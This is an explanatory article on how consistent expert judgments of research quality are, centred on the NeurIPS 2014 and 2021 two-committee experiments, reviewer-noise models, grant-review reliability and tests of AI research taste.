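# Verifying judgments of research quality when expert reviewers disagree

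## What is a judgment of research quality, and what would it mean to check one?

Researchers judge one another's work through peer review. A journal or conference asks several experts in the field to read a paper and recommend whether to publish it, and funding agencies choose among research proposals in much the same way. These recommendations and decisions shape what other scientists read, who gets hired and which research continues. But experts often disagree, and it is not obvious how to establish which of them is right.

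Suppose three experts read the same paper and score it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. These scores had fairly definite meanings on the scale used in 2014 by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reproduces. A 4 was an OK paper that still fell short, a 6 was marginally above the acceptance threshold, and an 8 was a clear accept, in the better half of accepted papers. So the first expert would reject the paper, the second leans weakly towards accepting it, and the third would argue for it. The average score is 6, but nobody can look up whether that is the right score.

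Splits this wide are common. In *DeepInstructor*, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 4 points for 51.7% of papers in the 2026 round of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. (ICLR's scale has only the even numbers from 0 to 10, so 4 points is two steps.) Only about a third of the pairs of reviewers who scored the same paper gave it the same score.

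### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at annual conferences. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track had 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers. The conference had three levels of chairs above the reviewers: 1,663 area chairs, each responsible for a batch of papers; 199 senior area chairs; and a few program chairs, who answer for the whole selection.

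Several reviewers (about four at ICLR) separately read a paper without its authors' names, and each writes a report and fills in scores. On the form in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, a reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score, and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the reply and can change their scores. The area chair then writes a summary with a recommendation and goes over it with a senior area chair. A committee is the group of reviewers and chairs who together decide on one copy of a submitted paper.

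Reviewers have traditionally given overall scores from 1 to 10, but the scale varies, and a score can't be interpreted without the wording on the review form. NeurIPS now uses a scale of 1 to 6, on which a 6 means a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact. In 2014, a 6 at NeurIPS meant a paper the conference could leave out.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.5% of submissions. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, or 27.4%, but the share rises to 39% if we exclude the more than 5,000 papers that were withdrawn before a decision. Many scores are close to the cut-off, so small differences of opinion matter a good deal. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), a study of how ICLR reviewers arrive at their ratings, includes a simple model that accepts the papers with the highest average scores. In that model, the decision would flip for about 30% of submissions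 if one of each submission's reviewers, chosen at random, moved their score by a single step.

Conference committees do more than average the reviewers' scores. When reviewers disagreed at NeurIPS 2025, the program chairs often looked for consensus between the area chair and the senior area chair. Many area chairs argued for papers that their reviewers disliked, and often succeeded. In other cases, an area chair found a serious problem that the reviewers had missed, and a highly rated paper was rejected. Overrides like these may correct a mistake or introduce one, and the scores and decisions alone are not enough to tell which.

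### What the judges are judging

According to ICLR's reviewer guide, a review should determine whether a paper will bring enough value to the community and contribute new knowledge. The reviewer does this by answering four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. A reader who doubts the claims can point to a broken step in a proof or a missing experiment, but significance is partly a forecast. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them, which nobody has had the chance to do at the time of the review.

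Novelty is how far an idea differs from all earlier work, including work the judge doesn't know. A reviewer can sincerely believe an idea is new and be wrong if it appeared in a paper they never read. Conferences ask reviewers about originality, which is slightly broader. NeurIPS, for example, also gives credit for new insight into existing methods.

Promise is the value an idea could have beyond what anyone has yet demonstrated. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for papers that depend on promise, meant for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. Promise has at least two parts, significance and feasibility, and an idea can have one without the other. Significance is the importance of the underlying problem. Feasibility is whether someone could carry the idea out and whether it would then work. Pei and colleagues interviewed 15 computer science professors about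 how they assess ideas, and the professors consistently cared about both, as well as novelty.

Execution means carrying out a research idea through experiments and a written report. Reviewers of a finished paper see the idea and its execution together and may find it hard to judge them separately, since a dull idea can come with flawless experiments. When reviewing a proposal, they see only the idea and have to imagine its execution.

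That second situation calls for research taste, the ability to tell, before the results are in, which problems, ideas and methods are worth pursuing. Researchers who try to measure taste in AI systems define it differently. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes choosing what to read as well as which problems and methods to pursue, and distinguishes taste from skill at execution. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) applies the term on a smaller scale, to judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. Only this last definition implies a standard for whether a judgment is right, namely what happens to the idea over the following years.

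### Agreement and correctness

Agreement is how often, or how closely, independent judges give the same verdict on the same item. It is fairly easy to measure by sending one paper to two committees that do not talk to each other and comparing their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence did this as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They note that agreement does not show that the decisions are right, since two committees that both picked papers by counting the references would agree on every paper and still be wrong.

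Disagreement is more informative than agreement, at least if each paper has a correct verdict. Suppose two committees differ on 20 papers out of 100. One committee must be wrong on each of those 20, so together they have made at least 20 mistakes, an average of ten each. They may have made more, because we can't tell from the comparison whether the 80 verdicts they agree on are right. But a paper may not have a single correct verdict. Cortes and Lawrence think part of the disagreement may come from reviewers weighing criteria such as rigour and originality differently, and reviewers who do so can disagree without either making an error.

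We can write a judge's score as *s* = *q* + *c* + *e*, where *q* is the quality the score is meant to capture, *c* is the shared error that all the judges make about that paper, and *e* is noise, the error peculiar to one judge. If the noise is independent across judges, averaging *n* scores divides its variance by *n* but leaves the shared error unchanged.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that independent judges have in common, from 0 to 1. With independent noise, it equals var(*q* + *c*) / (var(*q* + *c*) + var(*e*)). Validity is how well a judgment matches what it is meant to measure, which here means how closely *s* follows *q*. Because *c* is in the numerator with *q*, a prejudice common to the whole field raises reliability just as real insight does. The reference-counters have no noise, so their reliability is 1, but their validity depends on how closely the length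 of a paper's bibliography follows its quality.

Shared error is a practical worry for conference organizers. In its instructions to area chairs, NeurIPS warns that unfashionable subjects often lose out unfairly to more mainstream approaches. If all the reviewers share this bias, their scores will agree. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that, since committees will make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. A good paper on an unpopular subject then has some chance of acceptance, whereas it would have none if every committee held the same misconception.

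### What a judgment can be checked against

Since *q* cannot be measured directly, checking a judgment requires a stand-in for *q*. Researchers have used other experts' judgments, later outcomes, and the results of carrying out the idea.

Asking other experts is a quick way to check a judgment, and sometimes the only way. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They saw no option but to treat human judgment as the truth for tasks this hard to verify. Because humans often disagree, they looked for cases where experienced researchers agree and scored the models against those. This removes some of the noise, but it doesn't correct errors that the experts share. It also excludes the proposals that divide experts, which may well include the ones where good judgment matters most.

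A judgment of a paper's quality can also be checked against how the paper fares later. The usual measure is citations, the number of later papers that refer to it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trains its models on citations, and Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later. They concede that citations miss a paper's adoption in industry, its use in public policy and its effect on public understanding. Citations also depend partly on the judgment being checked, because a paper gets more readers when a prestigious conference accepts it.

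Zhong and colleagues use a different outcome. They had AI models write research proposals from literature that stopped at the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. They acknowledge that a proposal that matches no published paper may still be a good direction that the field has yet to take, so they asked experts to rate proposals without knowing where they came from. The unmatched proposals were rated lowest. That is reassuring about the method, but it means that the outcome-based check relied on expert opinion where the check was most in doubt.

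Running the experiment seems like the most decisive of these checks. It can also fill a gap in the historical record, since ideas nobody liked were mostly never tried. Kanke had AI agents propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers and state, for each one, a result that would count as a pass. A separate AI agent then attempted every experiment, including those the proposers had ranked last.

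Even so, much still depended on judgment. Four of the proposals tested nearly the same thing, whether a language model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but only three of the experiments passed. The fourth failed because its proposer had required a difference of 8 percentage points, while the others had required 5. Kanke also needed a panel of AI models to rate how valuable each result was, since a pass shows that something happened but not whether it was worth knowing. A failure may also be due to the execution rather than the idea. Each agent had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, which is enough for a pilot but too little to test many good ideas.

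A sudoku presents none of these difficulties. You check a finished grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. Everyone who does this properly will get the same, correct answer. Machine-checked proofs work on the same principle. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. Expert opinion adds nothing to that check, but it is still needed to judge whether the formal statement means what the author intended and whether the theorem was worth proving.

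Most judgments of research concern fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, so people have to use their judgment to assess the results. A fixed procedure can settle some questions about a paper, such as whether the code runs or the arithmetic is correct, but a paper can pass all of these checks and still be pointless.

Many people believe that judging a piece of research takes less effort, or less ability, than producing it. The literature calls these two tasks verification and generation, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as a standard example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. Plans to hand research over to AI depend heavily on this belief. AI systems would propose the ideas and run the experiments, perhaps better than any person could, while people kept control by approving the good work and training the systems to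 produce more of it. If checking is easier, people can steer systems that are more capable than they are. If it is not, they may end up approving whatever looks good to them. The question is pressing for AI safety research, much of which has no mechanical check. Baig and colleagues think developers might have to automate this research if automated AI development outpaces their ability to control the risks. AI does not yet seem to have taken over setting research agendas, the step that matters most here. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment of four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents for this step.

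## How often do independent groups of experts reach the same verdict on a paper?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes these as the only two experiments that directly measure how much a conference's decisions depend on who reviews the paper.

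### The two experiments

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence picked about 10% of the conference's 1,678 submissions at random for double review. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random but split the area chairs by hand, so that both groups had the expertise to cover the papers. Researchers whose papers were duplicated had to reply to two sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

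Before the results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would split on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. The committees split on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process.

| 2014 | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 1 accepts** | 22 | 21 |
| **Committee 1 rejects** | 22 | 101 |

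In 2021, when NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger experiment as program chairs, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They again chose 10% of submissions at random, and made a copy of each. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided the reviewers at random between the original and the copy. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs. Nobody on either committee knew that a second copy existed, whereas the area chairs in 2014 had known which papers were duplicates.

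When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. A committee could accept a paper as a poster, the usual form, or choose it for a spotlight or a talk. Across the whole conference, about one in seven accepted papers got a spotlight or a talk.

| 2021: copy (rows), original (columns) | Talk | Spotlight | Poster | Reject | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
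| **Talk** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Spotlight** | 0 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| **Poster** | 4 | 9 | 74 | 83 | 0 |
| **Reject** | 0 | 13 | 94 | 462 | 0 |
| **Withdrawn** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 118 |

Both committees accepted 99 papers, and both rejected 462. Only the committee reviewing the original accepted another 107, and only the committee reviewing the copy accepted another 96, so the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0% of the 882. Authors withdrew the remaining 118 papers after seeing their reviews.

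### How much better than chance is this?

Agreement on 77% of papers sounds high. But NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so two committees would often agree even if they drew lots.

The 2021 committees accepted 206 originals and 195 copies, an average of 22.7%. If each committee had accepted that share at random, the chance that the first accepted a given paper and the second rejected it would have been 0.227 × 0.773, or about 17.5%. The opposite split would have been just as likely, so the committees would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report this relative reduction as a 35% improvement over the random baseline.

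This improvement is the same quantity as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges. The usual formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Since 1 − *p*ₒ is the observed split rate and 1 − *p*ₑ is the split rate expected by chance, we can rearrange the formula:

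κ = 1 − (observed split rate / split rate expected by chance) = 1 − 0.230 / 0.351 ≈ 0.35

Kappa is 0 for judges who agree no more often than chance and 1 for judges who always agree. The real committees, with a kappa of 0.35, disagreed as often as two committees would if they always agreed on 35% of the papers and drew lots separately for the other 65%.

The 23.0% figure counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. That is a reasonable guess for most of them, since authors tend to withdraw papers after bad reviews, but neither committee decided on them. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6% (Huang gives a 95% interval of 23.6% to 29.8%). The average acceptance rate among these papers is 26.2%, so two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 38.7% of them, and kappa falls to 0.31.

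The lower kappa is the fairer one to compare with the 2014 kappa of 0.33, because the 2014 results also exclude the few papers that did not finish the process. The comparison shows no sign that the committees became less consistent over seven years, while submissions grew more than fivefold, although an experiment with 166 papers could easily miss a moderate change.

### Why half of the accepted papers would change

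In 2021, the two committees made 401 acceptances in total. In 203 of these (50.6%), the other committee rejected the same paper. If NeurIPS had rerun its review process with new committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

The committees disagreed on only 23% of all papers but on half of the accepted ones. Both figures come from the same 203 disagreements, divided by different totals. If *d* is the split rate and *a* is the acceptance rate, a second committee would reject *d* / 2*a* of the accepted papers. When *a* is below a quarter, much of the accepted list would change even if *d* is moderate. If papers were accepted by lottery, 77.3% of the list would change.

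Rejections were more consistent than acceptances because there were more of them. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted only 14.9%, or 18.0% if we leave out the withdrawn papers. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would reverse 22.7% of rejections. The 14.9% is about 35% below that, the same margin over chance as for acceptances, so these numbers don't show that committees recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones.

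The 2014 figure is similar but much less certain. The committees made 87 acceptances, and the other committee rejected the paper in 43 of these cases, or 49.4%. With so few acceptances, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would confirm between 38% and 64% of them. For 2021, Huang calculates a narrower range of 43% to 55%. He also explains that the number 50.6% appears in accounts of both experiments but measures different things. In 2014 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed, and in 2021 it is the share that the other committee reversed.

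Some accounts of the 2014 experiment give a worse figure. In Communications of the ACM, the machine learning researcher John Langford put the share of reversed acceptances at about 60%. He used the whole conference's acceptance rate, 22%, but the committees in the experiment accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers. The formula above gives 59% with a rate of 22% and 49% with a rate of 26%.

### Agreement is weakest at the top

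In 2021 the committees chose 29 originals and 25 copies for talks or spotlights, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Two random lists of that length would have had about one paper in common. When one committee chose a paper for a spotlight, the other rejected it in 26 of 48 cases. All six papers that one committee chose for a talk were accepted by the other as posters.

Area chairs had marked some decisions as close, which let Beygelzimer and colleagues work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. The table below also shows the split rates expected by chance.

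| What the committees would have accepted | Acceptance rate | Split rate | Split rate by chance | Kappa | Accepted papers the other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 0.08 | 89% |
| All but the posters marked as close to rejection | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 0.25 | 63% |
| The papers they did accept | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.35 | 51% |
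| Also the rejected papers marked as close to acceptance | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 0.35 | 43% |

(Beygelzimer and colleagues print 5.8% as the split rate for talks and spotlights, but their table of decisions gives 48 papers out of 882, or 5.4%.)

The first row has the lowest split rate, but its kappa is close to zero. Raw agreement can be misleading because two committees that each pick 3% of papers will agree on nearly every paper, since both leave out nearly all of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making NeurIPS much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more papers would not make them much less arbitrary.

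Part of the reason is that the best papers are hard to tell apart. A small error in a score rarely matters for a paper far below the cut-off, but it can easily decide which of two excellent papers gets a spotlight. Chairs choosing talks and spotlights also consider factors besides the scores, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience, and they may disagree more about that than about quality.

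Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, try to separate these two causes. Reading from a graph of the 2021 results, they estimate that about 25% of the top papers would have reappeared on the second list if the committees had taken the highest average scores, compared with the 11% that did when the chairs chose. In a simulation fitted to both experiments, a paper in the top 0.5% is accepted 98% of the time but gets a talk or a spotlight only 37% of the time. Raising the number of reviews from three to eight lifts the second figure only to 43%, because extra reviews don't reduce differences between chairs. This evidence is thin, because the lists had fewer than 30 papers and the gap between 25% and 11% is therefore about four papers. In the simulation, "quality" also means only what reviewers' judgments have in common.

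Still, the 2021 result is discouraging for anyone who wants experts to identify the most promising work. The committees were considerably better than chance at picking the top quarter of papers, but barely better than chance at picking the top 3%.

### What the area chairs said about the splits

After the conference announced its decisions, the program chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 split papers what the other committee had written, and asked what they thought of it. They got answers about 99 papers, but heard from both committees on only 18.

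In 48% of the answers, respondents said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The 7% is probably a poor guide to how often a committee was wrong, because people who answer such a survey may be more diligent than average and few people like to admit a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe three common situations based on the written comments: borderline papers, real differences over a paper's value, and problems that only one committee noticed. The verdict is much easier to check in some of these situations than in others.

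One area chair called the borderline cases "noise on the decision frontier". Both committees saw roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, but one was slightly more generous. More reviewers might settle which side of the line such a paper falls on, but that would be of little use, since the paper is about as good as those just above and below it. If we count pairs of verdicts as consistent when an area chair had marked the decision as close, the split rate drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. The second figure is approximate because some area chairs changed a decision without updating the mark. Area chairs had therefore marked about 30% of the splits as close before they knew that another committee existed. Afterwards, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. Some papers may have seemed borderline only after the area chair learned that other experts had disagreed.

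Differences over value are harder to resolve, since experts can weigh the same strengths and weaknesses differently. A third committee could show which opinion is more common, but not which is correct. Unanimity within a committee does not show that its decision is correct either. For 24 of the duplicated papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

When only one committee finds a flaw, it is usually specific enough to check. The area chairs mentioned incorrect proofs, faulty methods and very similar earlier work. Other people can look into such a problem once a reviewer has pointed it out, so the hard part is noticing it, and sometimes both committees will miss it.

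However, few of the split papers had a flaw serious enough to settle the decision. The program chairs had promised to accept any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected only four of the 203 split papers on this ground. In two more cases, the committees agreed that there was a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal, so reviewers sometimes still need judgment after they find a problem.

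Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 duplicated papers from 2021 into about 24,000 separate claims and match them across committees. The other committee made at least roughly the same point for only 34% of the claims. The overlap was higher for overall evaluations, such as a complaint that the work is incremental (40%), than for specific points that a reader could check against the paper (31%). The reviewers of a typical paper raised 27 different issues, and 81% of all issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

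The same study used a language model to check claims about 101 of the papers against the text. The text contradicted 18% of the specific claims. Points that both committees had raised were no more likely to be correct than points that only one had raised. The model had only the final versions, so it may have marked some fair criticisms as wrong because revisions had already addressed them. The sample also contains only papers that NeurIPS eventually accepted, and about two thirds of those had split their committees, so the overlap might be higher for an ordinary submission. But the low overlap fits with another result from 2021, when one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other set flagged 22, with only 3 papers in common.

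### Weaknesses of the experiments

The 2021 organizers asked authors to answer each set of reviews independently, but some did not. A few said they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors left comments only on that copy. This could make the committees look less consistent than they are, because only one of them heard the authors' defence. But NeurIPS accepted only two of these 50 papers, so failing to reply to one committee can explain very few of the 203 splits. Half-hearted replies are harder to identify. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, compared with 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues think that authors' behaviour may account for the difference.

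In 2014, area chairs knew which papers were duplicated and could have treated them slightly more leniently. Cortes and Lawrence could not rule this out, but the acceptance rate for those papers was not much higher than for the rest, and the difference could be due to chance.

### More recent evidence

Annual submissions to NeurIPS had reached 30,709 by 2026, over three times the 2021 total, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. No conference seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment at close to that size. The experiment NeurIPS designed for 2026 compares reviewers who can consult a language model with reviewers who cannot, and does not involve a second committee.

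Huang instead estimates split rates from the public scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. He fits a statistical model of how reviewers' scores vary and how scores turn into decisions, then simulates two committees for each paper. The committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the method predicted a split rate of 21.9% for the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, while the measured rate was 26.6%. The prediction rose to 25.7% when Huang added some randomness to the chairs' decisions. He found no clear trend in the split rate over the nine years, although submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold.

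The closest thing to a recent duplicate review comes from research funding. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* describes a trial by the Research on Research Institute and the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder. An expert panel judged about 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies, and the applicants separately judged one another's proposals. Eight in ten of the proposals the applicants chose for funding reached the final stage of the panel's review. This is a looser test than the one at NeurIPS, because a proposal can reach the final stage and still not be funded. Because one group was an expert panel and the other was the applicants themselves, any disagreement could also reflect the review method as well as the people.

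### Is grant review any more consistent?

Studies of grant review more often report the reliability of scores than compare the decisions of two panels. The largest recent one, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), draws on 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The reliability of the average score from all of an application's reviewers, typically three to five people, was 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

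We can compare these averages with those at NeurIPS, because the correlation between two similar committees' average scores estimates the reliability of such an average. That correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. By this measure, conference reviewers and grant reviewers are about equally consistent, even though grant reviewers mostly judge a plan rather than finished work.

Most older studies of grants also find low agreement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 in medical research. Researchers seem to expect low agreement too. In the survey reported in *Can't We Do Better?*, more than half of respondents expected that if two panels each chose 20 of the same 100 proposals, the second would disagree with at least half of the first panel's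 choices.

One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European fellowship and training programme, which found high agreement among reviewers even before they met to discuss a proposal. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If most proposals score near the top of the scale, reviewers' scores will be close together even if they would pick different winners.

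## How much information is left when reviewers disagree?

A reviewer's score depends partly on the paper and partly on the reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the size of each part with a statistical model they had used while running the 2014 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS). Some reviewers are harsher than others, and since at least 2002 area chairs had seen scores corrected for this alongside the original ones. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes that year's version of the correction.

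The model treats the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

The first part, *f*, is the quality of the paper and is the same for every reviewer. The offset *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity and is the same for every paper they read. The remainder, *ε*, is the reviewer's opinion of this paper, which may come from their expertise or tastes.

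Most reviewers read only about four papers, too few to estimate every offset and opinion precisely. The model therefore assumes that each part follows a normal distribution and estimates only its variance. The fitted variances were 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. Quality makes up 46% of the variance in raw scores. Once we subtract the estimated offsets, its share rises to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%.

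This is the reliability of a single reviewer and the expected correlation between two reviewers' corrected scores for the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence describe the scores as half objective and half subjective, where "objective" means only that the reviewers have it in common. In the earlier notation, *f* is *q* + *c*.

### Testing the model against the two committees

Averaging several reviews leaves *f* as it is and shrinks the variance of individual opinion. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

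*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists devised in 1910 to calculate how much more reliable a longer test would be. With *r* = 0.50 and three reviewers per paper, *R* is 0.75, so the average scores from two committees of three should have correlated at about 0.75.

The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence had expected 0.50, so they took this as support for the model, and Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, still reads it that way. But 0.50 is the figure for two single reviewers, and averages of three should correlate at 0.75. By the same formula, a committee correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55), or about 0.29. Neither the 0.75 nor the 0.29 appears in their paper, but both follow from the numbers they published.

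The decisions suggest the same thing. Cortes and Lawrence simulated two committees that each accepted the top papers at various acceptance rates, using scores that were half shared and half individual. At roughly the real acceptance rate, the second simulated committee also accepted 61% to 63% of the first one's choices. For the real committees, the figure was about 50%. That is close to the 51% expected at a 25% acceptance rate if scores are normally distributed and committee averages correlate at 0.55.

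The same calculation explains part of the committees' weak agreement on the top 3% in 2021. With that year's correlation of 0.59, it predicts that about 26% of one committee's top 3% would also be in the other's. That is in line with Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate but well above the actual 11%.

Split rates alone are not enough to determine how noisy the reviewers were. Before the scores were available, Price (2014) tried a similar model in *The NIPS Experiment* and found that the 2014 result was consistent with reviewer noise of one to four times the spread in paper quality. The variances that Cortes and Lawrence fitted imply a ratio of about 1, the low end of this range, and a reliability of 0.29 implies a ratio of about 1.6.

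### Why the committees agreed less than the model predicts

Chance probably doesn't explain why the correlation is 0.55 rather than 0.75. With 166 papers, the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65, well below 0.75. Randomness in the chairs' decisions doesn't explain the gap either, because the correlation is calculated from reviewers' scores.

Discussion is a better candidate. In 2014, reviewers had two two-week periods to discuss each paper and revise their reviews. If one reviewer moves a score towards a colleague's, the scores for that paper become more alike, and the model counts the similarity as paper quality. Huang raises the same problem with his own estimates for ICLR, where quality appears to account for between 38% (in 2021) and 58% of the variation in scores. Even the 2021 figure is higher than the single-reviewer reliability implied by the correlation between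 that year's NeurIPS committees, which is 0.26 with four reviewers per paper or 0.32 with three. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the two conferences.

Huang also tested which quality shares his comparison with the 2021 experiment could rule out. When he set the quality share to 0.7, simulated committees split on 11.5% of papers, far below the real rate. When he set it to 0.2, they split on 25.6%, which fits the experiment well. So the experiment rules out very consistent reviewers, but not reviewers who are much noisier than the ICLR scores suggest.

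Discussion can also make separate committees disagree more with each other. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and had them assess a pool of 25 real cancer research applications in four separate panels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, discussion raised agreement among reviewers within a panel from 0.09 to 0.55, but lowered agreement between panels from 0.23 to 0.10. For applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a nine-point scale. Only 12 applications met this condition, so the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.051).

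Beygelzimer and colleagues found that discussion barely changed the agreement between committees at NeurIPS in 2021. The correlation was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. This would make sense if reviewers mostly moved towards their own committee's average, because that would leave the average unchanged. In that case, 0.29 is a fair estimate of how reliable each 2014 reviewer was before discussion. If a persuasive reviewer instead pulls the whole committee in one direction, its members' scores share an error, and the Spearman–Brown formula no longer applies.

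### How many reviewers would be enough?

We can rearrange the formula to find how many reviewers it takes to reach a target reliability *R*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

Reaching a combined reliability of 0.8 takes about 4 reviewers per paper if each has a reliability of 0.50, and about 10 if each has a reliability of 0.29. Conferences already assign close to 4. Assigning 10 at NeurIPS 2025 would have required each reviewer to write more than ten reviews. Reaching 0.9 with reviewers whose reliability is 0.29 would take about 22 per paper.

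Judgments of impact seem to need even more reviewers. In 2014 reviewers also rated whether a paper was likely to have a major impact, using a scale with only two values. The two committees' average impact ratings correlated at 0.27, which implies that one reviewer's rating has a reliability of about 0.11 and that reaching 0.8 would take more than 30 reviewers. The low reliability is probably due in part to the scale, which forces reviewers to give the same rating to papers they consider quite different.

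Reliability also depends on which papers the reviewers are comparing. Suppose reviewers with a reliability of 0.29 assess a shortlist on which quality varies half as much, measured by variance. If their noise stays the same, their reliability falls to 0.17, and it takes about 20 of them for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. Reviewers who can sort ordinary submissions reasonably well may therefore be of little use for ranking the best ones.

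### From correlations to percentages

Many tests of research judgment ask which of two ideas is better and report how often two judges agree. A correlation can be converted into such a percentage if we assume that scores are normally distributed. When two judges' scores correlate at *r*, they prefer the same item in a randomly chosen pair with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. This gives 50% for unrelated scores and 100% for identical rankings. The 2014 committees' correlation of 0.55 becomes 68.5%.

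To calculate how often a judge would prefer the truly better item, we replace *r* in the formula with √*r*. This is the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality if the judges have nothing in common except true quality.

| Judge | Reliability | Two such judges agree | The judge is right, if there is no shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, from the committee correlation | 0.29 | 59% | 68% |
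| One reviewer, from the fitted variances | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| Committee of three | 0.55 | 68.5% | 77% |
| Ten reviewers | 0.80 | 80% | 85% |

The figures in the last column are higher because two judges can disagree when only one of them is wrong. Reviewer error also limits what a test against human labels can show. Assuming the lower reliability, a perfect judge would match a single reviewer's preferences on only 68% of pairs, and a judge that scored much higher would have to be predicting the reviewer's errors too. All of these figures are for random pairs. A test that leaves out close calls will show higher agreement even if the judges are no better.

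### Picking the best idea with a noisy judge

Even a judge who is often wrong can be useful for choosing among many candidates. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above.

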